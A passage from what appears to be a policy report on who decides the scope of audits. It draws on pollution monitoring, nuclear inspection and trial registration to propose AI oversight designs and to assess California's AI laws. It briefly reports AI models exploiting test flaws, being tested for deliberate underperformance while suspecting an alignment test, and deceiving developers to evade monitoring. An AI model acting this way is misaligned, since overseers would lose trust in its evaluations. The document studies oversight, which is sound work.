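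The size of the reduction depends heavily on a few very dirty plants that stayed under the old rules. Capping the most extreme 1% of readings cuts the estimated reduction from 0.21 to 0.11, though Duflo and colleagues had good reasons to think those readings were genuine. They tentatively estimate the new system's costs at $1,300 per plant and its benefits at $7,300.

### What the experiment cannot separate

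Every plant under the new rules got all the changes at once, so the experiment cannot show how much random assignment, central payment, backchecks or the accuracy bonus each contributed. The researchers had too few plants to test each change separately, and they doubted that some would work alone. A flat fee from a central pool would not stop a plant from choosing a lenient auditor. Random assignment would do little if the fee were too low to pay for the tests. Without backchecks, auditors could take a higher fee and still skip the tests.

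The evidence for the separate effects of two parts of the new rules is weaker. When the accuracy bonus began in the second year, the pollution that auditors reported at plants under the new rules rose by about 0.26 standard deviations relative to plants under the old rules. Nothing else obvious changed at that time, but the researchers did not assign the bonus at random. Backchecks may also have worked on their own, since recently backchecked audit firms became more accurate at plants under the old rules too. The Gujarat results are not evidence that randomly assigning auditors to plants would work without the other parts.

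The package mainly corrected tampering by auditors, who had been making up readings. It did much less about coverage. The law already fixed which pollutants to measure, but under both sets of rules plants knew the audit dates in advance and could run their pollution-control equipment on those days. Under the new rules, this could even make an honest auditor look inaccurate, because the unannounced backcheck might find the equipment off.

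Plants also had some control over whether an audit took place. About 30% filed no report in a given year. Some had closed or said the law did not cover them, but others risked a penalty, and the survey results suggest that especially dirty plants were among those that did not file. The Gujarat results are strong evidence that an overseer can make auditors more honest about what they measure, but they don't show whether the same package would stop a plant from influencing when, or whether, the measuring happens.

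### China's outsourced monitors

China tried a similar approach on a much larger scale, with the central government choosing and paying the operators. In late 2015 its environment ministry invited bids to run almost all of the country's roughly 1,500 national air monitoring stations, which city governments had operated until then. It divided the cities into 12 lots, most of them scattered across several provinces, and gave two lots to each of six firms. The ministry covered all the operating costs. It hoped that firms with stations spread so widely would not grow close to any one local government.

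The cities could still buy other things from the same firms, mostly equipment and services for extra monitoring in suburbs and industrial zones. Fisman and colleagues examined whether cities used these purchases to win over the firm that ran their stations. If a city just needed more equipment after 2016, its contracts with all six firms should have risen. A larger rise for the firm that ran the city's stations would suggest that the city wanted something from that firm in particular.

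Before the reform, a city and a firm in the sample had a 12.5% chance of signing a contract in a given quarter. Afterwards, the chance rose by 16.6 percentage points more for the firm running the city's stations than for the other five. The comparison accounts for lasting differences between pairs of cities and firms, and for changes that affected all of a city's or all of a firm's contracts in a given year.

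After a city first gave its own monitor a contract, its stations' reported PM2.5 fell by about 5% relative to other cities, but satellite estimates for the same places did not change. The two measures had moved together before the contract and diverged soon after it. Polluting plants within 15 kilometres of a station also became less likely to be penalised for air pollution than plants 30 to 45 kilometres away, but penalties for water and noise pollution showed no such shift.

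The rise in contracts came mainly from cities whose Communist Party secretary was 57 or younger at the 2018 National People's Congress. Older officials are rarely promoted, so they had less to gain from a better pollution record. A preference for suppliers the cities already knew would not explain this age pattern or the fall in reported pollution.

There is no direct evidence of how anyone lowered the readings. The stations sent their data automatically, so Fisman and colleagues doubt that the firms edited the figures. The drop in readings after a contract was smaller in rainy periods, when there is less to gain from spraying water around a station, which suggests that spraying may have been one method.

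The 16.6-point rise applies only to the 128 pairs of cities and firms that signed at least one contract between 2015 and 2018. Across all pairs, the rise was 1.2 points from a base of 0.9%. The chance more than doubled in both cases, but only 34 of the 291 cities with economic data for 2015 gave a contract to their own monitor.

Those cities were also more polluted than the rest and chose when to sign, so the effect of a contract is less certain than if contracts had been assigned at random. A firm might, for example, have kept readings high until a city paid. The researchers found no rise in readings before contracts and think a private company would hardly dare to extort a Chinese city government. The satellite estimates are independent of the stations but less precise.

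Fisman and colleagues also estimate, much more roughly, that in the more polluted half of cities, the contracts undid 65% to 130% of the improvement in air quality in cities that signed them. Satellite PM2.5 improved by 0.56 micrograms less in those cities than in similarly polluted cities without contracts. The range comes from dividing this loss by the effect of a different reform, automated real-time monitoring, which was introduced a year before the outsourcing. Another study had found that the monitoring lowered PM2.5 by between 0.42 and 0.86 micrograms. Fisman and colleagues detected no loss in the less polluted half of cities.

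The ministry had stopped cities from choosing their monitors or paying them for the monitoring, but cities could still pay the firms through other contracts. Fisman and colleagues suggest that the ministry could have barred firms from such contracts in cities they monitored. They add that this might have discouraged firms from bidding for the monitoring work, since local business may have been part of the attraction.

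### How much an AI auditor can rule out

Outside testers of AI models usually work for a developer that has chosen them. Their terms now matter to governments as well, since a White House accord and California law both deal with outside auditors. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, propose that auditors verify the safety and security claims of leading developers using non-public information, and that each audit state how much confidence it can support. They define four AI Assurance Levels, or AALs:

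- At AAL-1, an auditor spends a few weeks on one system, with access to several versions of the model and a limited amount of non-public information. This is the best that current practice achieves.
- At AAL-2, the audit takes months, covers company practices as well as one or more systems, and depends less on the company's own statements. Brundage and colleagues want the most advanced developers to reach this level soon.
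- At AAL-3 and AAL-4, auditors would also look for deliberate deception. At AAL-4 they could rule out any deception large enough to matter. Neither level is feasible yet.

At the two lower levels, an auditor can catch a company's mistakes but is less likely to catch a company that is hiding something, because the auditor still depends on the company to reveal what there is to examine. Brundage and colleagues call one resulting error "portfolio blindness". A developer may have dozens of checkpoints, versions made for particular customers and internal tools with wider permissions than the public product. An auditor could correctly find that the main product is well controlled but miss a riskier model running elsewhere in the company.

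They recommend auditing the whole company for this reason, including its computing hardware. If a developer cannot account for how some of its chips were used, it may have a training run or an internal deployment that the auditor does not know about. An audit can also go out of date when the company loosens a filter or gives the model a new tool, so they want findings to expire automatically once the assumptions behind them no longer hold.

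### Who decides what to test

Brundage and colleagues want auditors to define the metrics instead of confirming the ones a company has picked. Developers have kept more control. Frontier Model Forum's *Third-Party Assessments* (2025) describes the practices of the large AI companies that belong to this industry body. More than 100 researchers and heads of organisations took a position closer to Brundage and colleagues' in a public letter about outsiders who work inside a company, AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026).

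| Question | Frontier Model Forum | Brundage and colleagues | AI Evaluator Forum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who chooses the auditor? | The developer | The company, under standard terms that prevent shopping for a lenient auditor | The company, from organisations independent of it |
| Who pays? | Funding models still to be developed | Alternatives to payment by the company need urgent study | Open, but pay must not depend on findings |
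| Who sets the scope? | The developer decides when and how deeply to involve assessors | The auditor, within a standard process | Evaluators choose their methods, and several organisations cover different risks |
| What can the auditor see? | The minimum necessary | More at higher assurance levels | What senior staff doing similar work can see |
| What can the public see? | Rules for sharing findings still to be developed | A summary or redacted report | Findings and evidence, after limited redaction |

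The Frontier Model Forum gives several reasons for caution: few organisations can do this work well, a developer's own staff know its systems best, and a careless assessor could leak trade secrets or details that help attackers get around safeguards. These are good reasons to restrict who sees a model's inner workings, but weaker reasons to let the developer control the timing, because a company can protect its secrets equally well whenever the assessor tests.

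The forum's members let some outside assessors develop and select their own tests, in what the forum calls an open-ended assessment. But the developer can decide which organisation to invite, when the assessment starts and which version of the model the assessor gets. In a confirmatory assessment, the outsider checks work the developer has already done, for example by judging whether a biology test measures dangerous skill or only textbook knowledge. A good reviewer may point out omissions, but starts from the developer's choice of what to study.

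OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) concentrates on method and does not discuss who should choose or pay evaluators. It explains how much a result can depend on the *harness*, the software that gives a model its tools and memory and lets it retry failed steps. Results can also depend on the computing budget. In hacking tests by the UK's AI Security Institute, a tenfold increase in the amount of text a model could process improved performance by up to 59%, and performance was still rising at the largest budget. OpenAI therefore wants evaluators to state the budget and, if performance is still rising, to call the result a lower bound.

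OpenAI also asks outside evaluators of its models to run at least a baseline test with Codex, its own software for coding agents. In tests for dangerous abilities, this request works against OpenAI's interest in looking safe, because better tools make such abilities more likely to show up. Evaluators may also go beyond the baseline, which leaves them some independence even though the audited company chooses one of their tools. The risk of bias is greater in comparisons between companies, where OpenAI suggests Codex as one possible common harness. If Codex suits OpenAI's models better than its rivals', testing all of them with it would favour OpenAI.

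The playbook also gives examples of why access matters. METR first estimated that GPT-5.4 could complete tasks that take a person about 13 hours, then cut this to about six after excluding successes in which the model had exploited flaws in the test. Apollo Research, another evaluator, tested whether GPT-5.5 would deliberately do badly when a high score might lead its developer to remove its abilities or block its release. The model answered correctly, but in 52% of the samples its written reasoning showed at least moderate signs that it suspected an alignment test. A tester who saw only the answers would have had no reason to doubt the result. OpenAI has given METR and Apollo access to such reasoning since GPT-5, but it decides where the access is needed.

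### Evaluators inside the company

The public letter of September 2026 came after AI companies spoke in favour of embedding outside evaluators. The signatories, including the computer scientists Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell, welcomed the idea but set five minimum conditions. Evaluators should be independent of the company and keep full editorial control. Companies should embed several organisations with different views and expertise. Evaluators should be open about their methods, findings and terms, and companies should not retaliate over unflattering conclusions. Evaluators should have the same access as highly privileged staff, except to sensitive data about customers and other outsiders.

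Some of these conditions address problems found in the pollution studies. The AI Evaluator Forum letter would rule out evaluators that have other significant business with the company. Chinese cities appear to have won over their monitors through such business, and an AI company could similarly reward a friendly evaluator with a consulting contract or a large order for training data. The letter also allows redactions only for a limited time and only to protect intellectual property, customers' information, privacy, security and public safety, so a company could not redact a finding just because it was embarrassing.

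The letter leaves the choice of evaluator to the company. An evaluator that wants to be invited back has a reason to be lenient, even if no payment depends on its findings. The signatories want funding arrangements that would keep an evaluator in business after a critical report, which would reduce this pressure. Gujarat removed the plant's choice by assigning auditors at random, but it had 42 audit firms to draw on in the first year, all certified to do the same job. AI has few qualified evaluators, and a lottery might assign biologists to test a model's hacking skills unless each specialty had its own lottery.

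Backchecks would also be harder to do in AI testing. The Gujarat colleges could sample the same chimney a few days later with the same equipment. To repeat an AI test, a second team may need a near-identical version of the model and a full record of the original procedure. The Frontier Model Forum says this is often difficult. Models can also answer the same question differently each time. A second team could still repeat a random selection of tests, provided the company kept the tested version and let both teams use it.

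### Whether auditors have allegiances of their own

An auditor that has no obligation to the company may still not be neutral. Duflo and colleagues cite work by the psychologist Max Bazerman and others suggesting that auditors cannot stay impartial when deeply involved in their clients' interests. The Gujarat results partly address this concern, because the same audit firms reported more truthfully once their incentives changed. But those auditors spent about three days a year at each plant, while an embedded evaluator might spend months among a company's staff and could come to see the risks as they do.

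Evaluators also have an interest in rules that require audits, which would bring them work and influence. *Frontier AI Auditing* was written partly by staff of METR, Apollo Research and other organisations that assess AI systems or companies, and the heads of several evaluation organisations signed the public letter in a personal capacity. A company that receives a harsh report could also argue that people who became evaluators because they fear AI were always likely to find something alarming.

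Those interests are a reason to check an evaluator's work, but they do not show that it is wrong. If the evaluator publishes its method, critics can look for errors whatever its motives. Brundage and colleagues would make auditors disclose financial ties and wait before moving between AI companies and audit work. They would let companies correct factual errors but not influence the conclusions. The signatories of the letter want companies to embed organisations with differing viewpoints and let those organisations explain publicly where they disagree. If an evaluator known for its warnings and one known for its scepticism agree about a model, the charge of bias is much less convincing, though their agreement counts for less if the company picked both of them.

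Brundage and colleagues also propose a nonprofit body to audit the auditors, modelled on the one that oversees accountants of American public companies. The government would approve the body's standards, and the body could withdraw an auditor's accreditation. It would also need protection from capture. Duflo and colleagues warned that the colleges doing the backchecks in Gujarat, where the system ran for only two years, might eventually have begun to collude with the auditors.

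## Designs that take coverage out of the overseen party's hands

An independent auditor can still reach the wrong conclusion if the company chooses which records the auditor sees. Overseers in nuclear inspection, pollution control, policing and medicine have used five designs to take such choices away from the overseen party. They draw cases at random, require recording by default, fix the measurements in advance, compare the record with a second source, or penalize gaps in the record. Most of these designs need a complete list of what there was to measure, and the overseen party usually keeps that list.

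### Random selection by the overseer

Imagine that an AI model misbehaves in a share p of its sessions and that the overseer picks n sessions at random. Each pick has a probability of 1 − p of being a good session, so the chance that all n are good is (1 − p)ⁿ. That gives:

chance of finding at least one bad session = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If 2% of sessions are bad, 150 picks will include at least one with probability 1 − 0.98¹⁵⁰, or 95%. The total hardly matters, so 150 picks work about as well for ten million sessions as for ten thousand. A developer that doesn't know which sessions the overseer will pick cannot tidy them up beforehand. If all 150 turn out to be good, the overseer can be fairly confident that fewer than 2% are bad, but not that none are. Rare problems take many more picks:

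| Share of sessions that are bad | Picks needed for a 95% chance of finding one |
|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | 29 |
| 1 in 50 | 149 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 2,995 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 29,956 |

The calculation assumes that reviewers recognise every bad session they read. If they miss half of them, the chance of catching at least one in 150 picks falls from 95% to 78%.

An incomplete list does more damage. Suppose a developer has a million sessions, 20,000 of them bad, and gives the overseer a list that omits 50,000 sessions from an internal tool. If 18,000 of the bad sessions came from that tool, only 2,000 of the 950,000 listed sessions are bad, and 150 picks have a 27% chance of finding at least one bad session. The overseer could also remain unaware that the tool exists, even after following the procedure perfectly.

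Nuclear inspectors have worked on both problems for decades. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) checks that states are not diverting nuclear material from peaceful uses. In 2024 it carried out more than 3,000 checks in the field at over 1,300 facilities and other locations, according to Nuclear Engineering International. To decide how many containers to measure, it uses this formula:

n = N × (1 − β^(1/D))

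N is the number of containers, and β is the risk inspectors accept of missing a diversion. D is the smallest number of containers a state would have to falsify to divert the amount of material the agency is looking for. If there are 1,000 containers and a state would need to falsify 20, inspectors need 109 measurements for a 90% chance of selecting at least one falsified container. The agency also uses lower levels of 50% and 20%, which would take 35 and 12 measurements. Ten independent checks at the 20% level would have an 89% chance of finding a lasting diversion.

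Inspectors also have to stop an operator from adjusting its records once it knows they are coming. In *Use of Mailbox Approach, Video Surveillance, and Short-Notice Random Inspections*, Boyer, Gordon and Jo (2006) describe a method already used at fuel plants and propose extending it to uranium enrichment plants. Each day the operator enters the status of its uranium cylinders in a tamper-resistant computer, the "mailbox", and then keeps the cylinders on site for an agreed period. Inspectors arrive at short notice on a random date, open the mailbox and compare the cylinders with the entries the operator has already committed to.

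The method burdens both sides. In Boyer and colleagues' example, the operator would have to hold cylinders for 32 days if the agency made six visits a year. With 18 visits, the operator would hold them for only 11 days, but the agency would have to pay for three times as many trips. Boyer and colleagues thought that 10 to 14 visits would suit both.

Checking declared cylinders cannot reveal undeclared ones, so inspectors would also look for cylinders attached to the machinery that did not appear in the mailbox. Cameras would show whether the operator removed any between the announcement and the inspectors' arrival. In the example, an operator that secretly uses a fifth of its capacity needs 19 days to produce the benchmark quantity of 75 kilograms of uranium-235 in low-enriched uranium. It would avoid the two-week annual inventory, which leaves 351 days when it could do this. The chance that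 at least one of r random visits falls within those 19 days is 1 − (1 − 19/351)ʳ. Thirteen visits give about a 50% chance, and 54 give 95%. These figures are calculations, and nobody can check them against the true number of secret diversions.

To inspect sites that a state has not declared as nuclear facilities, the agency relies on a separate agreement called an additional protocol. Where one is in force, inspectors can visit certain other locations to look for undeclared material, usually with at least 24 hours' notice. All of this depends on the state letting them in. After military attacks on some of Iran's nuclear facilities, the agency's director general urged Iran to let inspection work restart (IAEA, 2025) and insisted that it could not suspend its agreement under any circumstances. But the agency could not send inspectors to a site that Iran kept closed.

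An AI developer could use a similar mailbox. Each day it would send the overseer a digital fingerprint of its session log, a short code that no longer matches if anyone alters the log. The overseer would later choose sessions to inspect by number, and would notice if the developer had rewritten or deleted any since sending the fingerprint. The fingerprint doesn't prove that the log was complete when it was made. To test that, the overseer could compare the number of logged sessions with customers' bills or with how heavily the developer used its chips.

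### Recording by default

Random selection works only if someone recorded the cases. When recording is the default, nobody decides case by case whether to switch the instrument on.

China tested this on a large scale when it automated its air monitoring, with cities switching over on different dates. *Can Technology Solve the Principal-Agent Problem?* (Greenstone, He and colleagues, 2022) compared the pollution that cities reported just before and just after the switch. There was no reason for actual pollution to change suddenly on that date, so a jump would suggest that cities had been underreporting. Reported PM10 rose by 35% immediately and stayed higher. It rose in more than 70% of the cities, according to the American Economic Association, so a few dishonest cities cannot account for the result. Online searches for face masks and air filters also increased afterwards, which suggests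 that the earlier figures had led people to buy too little protection.

The study does not separate selective recording from tampering, because automation made both harder. New instruments might also have read higher than the old ones, but that would not easily explain why an earlier version of the paper (Greenstone, He and colleagues, 2020) found greater underreporting in poorer cities.

Better records can also change what officials do. In *Informed Enforcement*, Axbard and Deng (2024) studied cities where central government criteria determined the number of pollution monitors. Real-time monitoring led local officials to take more action against polluting firms and target it better, and total pollution fell.

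Automation did not end the cheating. *Discussion of "Strategic Capture of Monitors"* (Yang, 2026) describes a 2018 case in Linfen, Shanxi province, where one of the six outside contractors ran the stations. People blocked air inlets, sprayed sensors, pointed electric fans at the sampling ports, and switched equipment off and restarted it at night. Readings fell by 30% to 50%. The authorities detained 16 people, including environmental officials and contractor staff, and a former director went to prison for two years. Only switching the equipment off was a decision about coverage, and it happened even though the stations were supposed to record continuously.

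A fixed instrument also misses anything outside its range. In 2003 China's central government began using several hundred water monitoring stations to judge local officials. A station can detect only pollution from upstream, so officials were strict with polluters just upstream and lenient with those downstream, according to the University of Chicago's *Using Political Incentives to Fight Pollution is Costly and Inefficient*.

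Police body cameras allow a comparison between recording by default and recording by choice. Ariel, Sutherland and colleagues (2016), in *Increases in police use of force in the presence of body-worn cameras*, report on ten experiments involving 2,122 officers. A lottery determined on which shifts officers wore cameras. The rules told them to record every encounter with the public on those shifts, apart from a few agreed exceptions such as serious sexual violence cases and meetings with informants. Across all ten sites, cameras made no significant difference to how often officers used force. But not every site followed the rules, and the results varied with how much choice officers had:

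| What officers did | Sites | Use of force on camera shifts, compared with other shifts |
|---|---|---|
| Followed the recording rules | 3 | 37% lower |
| Chose when to record on camera shifts, but left cameras off on other shifts | 3 | 71% higher |
| Used cameras as they chose on all shifts | 4 | No difference |

This subgroup analysis is weaker evidence than the experiments themselves. The researchers planned it in advance, but the lottery assigned shifts to cameras, not police forces to strict or loose rules, so forces that followed the rules may have been better run in other ways. Two of the three forces that followed them had very small trials, with 22 and 23 frontline officers. Officers also reported their own use of force. Ariel and colleagues do not know why force rose at the sites in the second row, but suggest that switching a camera on during a tense encounter may make a suspect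 more aggressive. The result fits the idea that a camera restrains officers only if they cannot choose when it runs, but establishing that would require an experiment that assigned the rules at random.

An AI company that recorded by default would log every session unless it fell under a published exception, such as a hospital's confidential work. Switching the log off would create an entry with the time and the name of the person responsible. The rule would also have to cover internal use, or it would miss activity such as the internal work that OpenAI had not been monitoring.

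### Fixing coverage in advance

Even when the record is complete, the overseen party can choose which results to emphasise. Medical researchers often measure many outcomes in a single trial. If a drug does nothing and they test ten independent outcomes, each with a 2.5% chance of showing a significant benefit by luck, there is a 22% chance that at least one will. Researchers who can choose the main outcome after seeing the data can then report a success. Registration prevents this by making them name the main outcome publicly beforehand.

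*Likelihood of Null Effects of Large NHLBI Clinical Trials Has Increased* (Kaplan and Irvin, 2015) examined 55 large trials of drugs and dietary supplements for heart and circulatory disease, all funded by the US National Heart, Lung, and Blood Institute.

| | Published before 2000 | Published in 2000 or later |
|---|---|---|
| Trials | 30 | 25 |
| Researchers registered the trial before publishing | 0 | 25 |
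| Significant benefit on the main outcome | 17 (57%) | 2 (8%) |
| Comparison group took a placebo | 18 (60%) | 16 (64%) |

In 12 of the 25 later trials, researchers found a significant benefit on an outcome related to heart disease other than the main one. If they had been free to choose the main outcome afterwards, nearly half the trials might have looked successful, close to the earlier rate.

There are other possible explanations. Ordinary heart care improved over the period, so new treatments had less to add. Outside researchers had initiated most of the earlier trials, but the institute was directly involved in nearly 80% of the later ones and may have chosen questions whose answers were more uncertain. Drug companies were also producing fewer new heart drugs, though Kaplan and Irvin doubt that this matters much, because regulators had already approved the treatments in these trials.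 The number of trials that found a significant reduction in total deaths also fell, from five to at most one. Death is hard to redefine, so this could mean that something besides registration had changed, although the drop is small enough to be chance.

Low success rates are also common in very large trials generally. *Agreement Between Mega-Trials and Smaller Trials*, a review of 120 such trials, found a significant benefit on the main outcome in 33, or 28%. Kaplan and Irvin say they cannot show that registration caused the fall. Every later trial was registered and no earlier one was, so the data cannot separate the effect of registration from that of anything else that changed around 2000. Their count of other significant outcomes is the best reason to think registration accounts for a good part of the fall.

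An AI developer could register its tests before training ends. The entry would name the hazards, the tests, the number of attempts, the score that would count as dangerous and the rule for choosing the checkpoint. The developer would later have to report a result for each test or explain why there is none. Readers would then notice if a developer registered twelve tests but described only nine in its system card.

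Registering a weak test doesn't make it stronger. A developer that has already tried an early checkpoint could choose to register only the tests it expects the final model to pass, so it would also have to disclose those trial runs. No one can register a test for a danger that no one has thought of, so the developer should be free to add tests later, as long as it labels them as additions.

### Comparing a second source routinely

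An overseer can sometimes check a record against one that the overseen party did not make. The US embassy ran its own air monitors in five Chinese cities. Turiel and Kaufmann, in *Evidence of air quality data misreporting in China*, compared the monitors' hourly PM2.5 readings with those from government stations between January 2015 and June 2017, looking for times when the usual relationship between the two did not hold. In four of the cities, they found evidence that government stations underreported pollution when the air was bad. Both sets of readings could still show the air improving over the years, and Turiel and Kaufmann do not dispute that it was.

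A comparison is most useful when the overseer makes it regularly and decides beforehand how large a discrepancy will trigger an investigation. Fisman and colleagues show that after China handed its stations to outside contractors in 2016, satellite readings fell briefly and then levelled off, while the stations' readings kept falling. A routine check could have detected that divergence within a year or two. The central government had already made one kind of comparison easier. Where it split a province's cities into two groups, it barred any contractor from winning both, so that neighbouring cities would often have different operators.

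A second source can also be wrong or measure something slightly different. The satellite readings that Fisman and colleagues used cover a radius of 10 kilometres around each station. Yang points out that if a city moved polluting businesses from 2 kilometres away to 7, the air at the station would become cleaner while the satellite average stayed the same, which would look just like tampering. A satellite may also be too imprecise to detect a real improvement. Yang suggests checking the stations' own records for other signs of tampering, such as missing data, sudden drops at night and reports of malfunctions. If these become more common when pollution surges and less common when other inspectors are in town, they are unlikely to be accidental.

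For AI systems on the market, second sources could include customer complaints, incident records from hospitals or the police, and outsiders' tests of the public version. The overseer would compare these with the developer's own reports every month or quarter. If customers described a type of failure missing from the developer's reports, the overseer would ask to see the logs. Internal deployment has far fewer second sources. Chip use is one possibility, but it could show only that a large system was running, not what it did.

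### Making gaps costly

If an overseer replaces each missing reading with a value s, the overseen party gains by hiding any reading it expects to be higher than s. If s is the average of the other readings, the party gains by hiding any day it expects to be above average. If s is the highest possible value, it gains nothing by hiding any day. The agency that ran the Jersey City monitor studied by Mu and colleagues faced almost no consequences for a modest number of missing days.

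A high substitute value also penalizes operators for genuine breakdowns. If the true average is 10, a monitor fails on a random 2% of days, and the overseer fills in 100 for each missing day, the official average rises to 11.8. Halving the number of breakdowns would halve the penalty, which gives the operator a reason to buy a spare monitor. American power plants already face this kind of pressure under the sulphur dioxide rules.

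Assuming the worst about missing logs quickly becomes unworkable when incidents are rare. Suppose a rule allows an AI system one serious incident per 1,000 sessions, and the developer loses the logs of five sessions in every 1,000. If every lost session counts as an incident, the system breaks the rule even if it did nothing wrong. A more practical rule would stop the system from working whenever logging stops. The developer would lose business during the outage, but no session would go unrecorded. For tests before release, the equivalent is to withhold approval until the developer has run the missing test.

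The nuclear rules offer a milder option. A state that cannot give inspectors the access they are entitled to should make every reasonable effort to satisfy them another way, for example at a nearby location. Similarly, an AI developer that legally could not show an evaluator certain conversations might have to let the evaluator run its own tests on the same tool.

Penalties for gaps can push a party towards tampering instead. Officials in Chang'an had no lawful way to switch off their monitor, so they stuffed cotton into it. An overseer that penalizes gaps therefore also needs to check that the readings are real. But making evasion harder helps even if some people still attempt it. Yang argues that China's outsourcing did some good because officials who had been able to interfere with readings for free now had to award real contracts to get the same result.

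### The case for informed discretion

These designs all limit the choices of the people who know the most about the system. A developer's staff may know that their model behaves strangely only when it uses a particular software tool. Suppose that one session in 10,000 goes wrong overall, but one in 50 does when the model uses that tool. An overseer choosing at random from all sessions would need to review about 30,000 to have a 95% chance of finding a failure, which would take about 5,000 hours at ten minutes each. An overseer who knew about the tool could get the same chance by reviewing about 150 sessions that used it, in 25 hours.

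Buck Shlegeris suspects that outsiders should produce only a small subset of the facts that matter when AI risks become serious, and that companies should report the rest. Shlegeris distinguishes producing facts, for example by trying to break into a company's computers, from analysing what the facts imply about risk. The two jobs may need quite different skills, and Shlegeris doubts that one organisation needs to do both. If Shlegeris is right that companies should report most of the facts, an overseer will depend heavily on company data however many evaluators it hires, so it matters more how the company chose that data.

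Confidentiality is a weaker argument for leaving the choice to the company, because an overseer can protect secrets and still decide what to examine. The IAEA's rules let a state ask for *managed access*, which protects commercial secrets and information that could help others build weapons, but the arrangements must not stop inspectors from doing what is needed to give credible assurance that nothing undeclared is there. Brundage and colleagues suggest similar measures for AI, such as letting only part of an audit team see certain documents, on the company's premises and under a strict confidentiality agreement.

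The best evidence for using informed judgment comes from factory inspections in India. In *The Value of Regulatory Discretion*, Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2018) worked with an environmental regulator to double the inspection rate at a group of plants by adding randomly assigned visits. Compliance improved only slightly, and the random visits found fewer extreme violators than the visits the regulator chose. When choosing for itself, the regulator visited half of the plants less than once a year, while those it expected to be the dirtiest might get ten visits. The researchers estimated that the regulator's chosen inspections reduced pollution three times as much as the same number of random ones would have.

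The factor of three comes from simulations with a model based on the experiment, so it is less certain than the finding about extreme violators. The regulator's information was also poor, and Duflo and colleagues expect that better monitoring would reduce emissions further.

These results support giving the overseer discretion over what to inspect. The regulator chose which plants to visit, and it wanted to find the dirty ones. A plant would have known even better where to look, but would have had a reason to send inspectors elsewhere. Similarly, an AI developer has valuable knowledge and may sincerely want to find dangers, but it also has a product to sell. An overseer can ask the developer where the dangers are and still decide for itself where to look.

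Targeted inspections cannot show how common a problem is. A regulator that visits mainly the dirtiest plants will find many violations and may conclude that most plants break the law. It may also never discover that it is wrong about the plants it rarely visits.

### A mixed design

An overseer can combine the developer's knowledge with its own choices and some random selection. For an AI model, this could work as follows:

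- The developer lists every version of the model and every place where it is in use, including inside the company. It proposes tests and explains its reasons before it knows the results.
- The overseer adds tests that the developer left out, drawing on incidents at other companies, complaints and its own suspicions.
- The overseer picks sessions at random from the full list, and picks some of the developer's tests for outsiders to repeat.
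- The developer provides a result for every item or accepts the cost of a gap.
- The overseer regularly compares the list itself with a second source, such as chip use.

Nuclear inspection already works similarly. The state declares its material, inspectors measure a random sample of it, and they can ask for access elsewhere when they find inconsistencies. Brundage and colleagues would also let AI auditors change the scope of their work as issues emerge. Their proposal combines thorough periodic reviews, extra reviews after a major release or serious incident, and automated monitoring of things that change quickly.

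Suppose the overseer can have 1,000 sessions reviewed. It might take 600 from areas the developer considers risky, 250 from areas the overseer is worried about and 150 at random. The first 600 would probably contain the most failures. The overseer could use the random 150 to estimate roughly how common failures are overall and to test the developer's judgment. If those 150 included two failures of a kind that the developer's plan never mentioned, the overseer would have good reason to distrust the plan and take fewer sessions from the areas the developer chose next time.

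A random sample this small would probably miss a failure that occurs once in 10,000 sessions, so the overseer still depends on somebody knowing where to look for rare and severe dangers. It therefore has to avoid punishing developers for reporting such dangers. If a company loses as much by reporting a danger as it would if the overseer found it, the company has a reason to propose only tests it expects to pass and hope the overseer doesn't find the danger. The penalty should be much heavier when the overseer finds a danger that the developer knew about and left off its list.

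## Who decides coverage under current AI rules

The mixed design needs an overseer that can see a developer's full list of models, add its own tests and repeat some of the developer's. Most current AI rules leave the choice of models and tests to the developer. The European Union has a clear legal power to test models itself, and the US government tests some models under a voluntary scheme whose criteria are secret.

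### California's disclosure law

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, known as SB 53, took effect in January 2026. It applies to models trained with very large amounts of computing power, and its main duties fall on developers with annual revenue above $500 million. *Business and Professions Code section 22757.12* requires each of these developers to publish and follow a safety framework that describes how it sets thresholds for dangerous abilities and how it approaches using outside assessors. The section doesn't name a test that the developer must run, set a score that would count as dangerous, or require the developer to hire an outside assessor.

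The law itself limits its scope to catastrophic risk, broadly the risk of a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or does over $1 billion in damage. It would not cover a model that manipulates its users into bad purchases.

By the time a developer releases a new model, it must publish summaries of the risk assessments it made under its framework, their results and the extent to which outside evaluators took part. If it ran twelve tests but its framework called for only nine, it could argue that the summary need cover only the nine. The same duty applies to a "substantially modified" version, but the framework also covers how the developer decides which modifications are substantial. A developer that makes many small updates might go a long time without publishing a new report.

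The developer sends summaries of its risk assessments for internal deployment to the state's Office of Emergency Services every three months or on "another reasonable schedule specified by the large frontier developer".

Developers must also report critical safety incidents to that office within 15 days. One type of incident is a model deceiving its developer, outside a test, to get around controls or monitoring. The deception counts only if it shows that catastrophic risk has materially increased. The developer judges this first, much as self-driving car companies judged which takeovers were necessary for safety. The California Legislature exempted both the incident reports and the internal-use summaries from the state's public records law, so the office may hold evidence that the public cannot request.

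SB 53 bans materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, unless they are reasonable and made in good faith. "Misleading" is broader than "false", so the ban might catch a developer that summarised only its good results, though it would not catch one that never ran the tests. The rule on redactions is stronger. A developer that removes something from a published document must describe what kind of information it removed and why, as far as it safely can, and keep the full version for five years.

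SB 53 trusts companies to design their own safety practices and disclose the evidence, while giving public bodies some means to check it. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Ziosi and colleagues, 2026), an assessment for the Carnegie Endowment, explains the case for this approach, which is that companies hold much of the expertise and AI changes so fast that detailed rules could lock in bad policy. The assessment calls the law a critical first step and concludes that California must strengthen its system for evaluating models and make sure the government learns enough about serious incidents. After contributing to the assessment, one of its writers joined Anthropic and one of its advisers joined OpenAI.

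New York and Illinois have also passed laws on safety frameworks and incident reporting, according to the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026).

### California's laws on auditors

In 2024, the California Legislature passed a stricter bill, SB 1047, which would have required developers to hire an outside auditor every year from 2026 and show the attorney general the unredacted report on request. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it. Two laws that California enacted in September 2026 regulate auditors, but neither requires a developer to hire one.

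The first, SB 813, tells a state agency to set criteria by 1 January 2028 for designating "independent verification organizations", which assess the risks of AI systems. The text, in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), settles several questions about coverage:

- No company has to use one of these organisations before it develops or sells a model.
- The organisation proposes its own benchmarks and methods when it applies to the state.
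- It may take payment from the company it assesses, at market rates, as long as the payment doesn't depend on the result.
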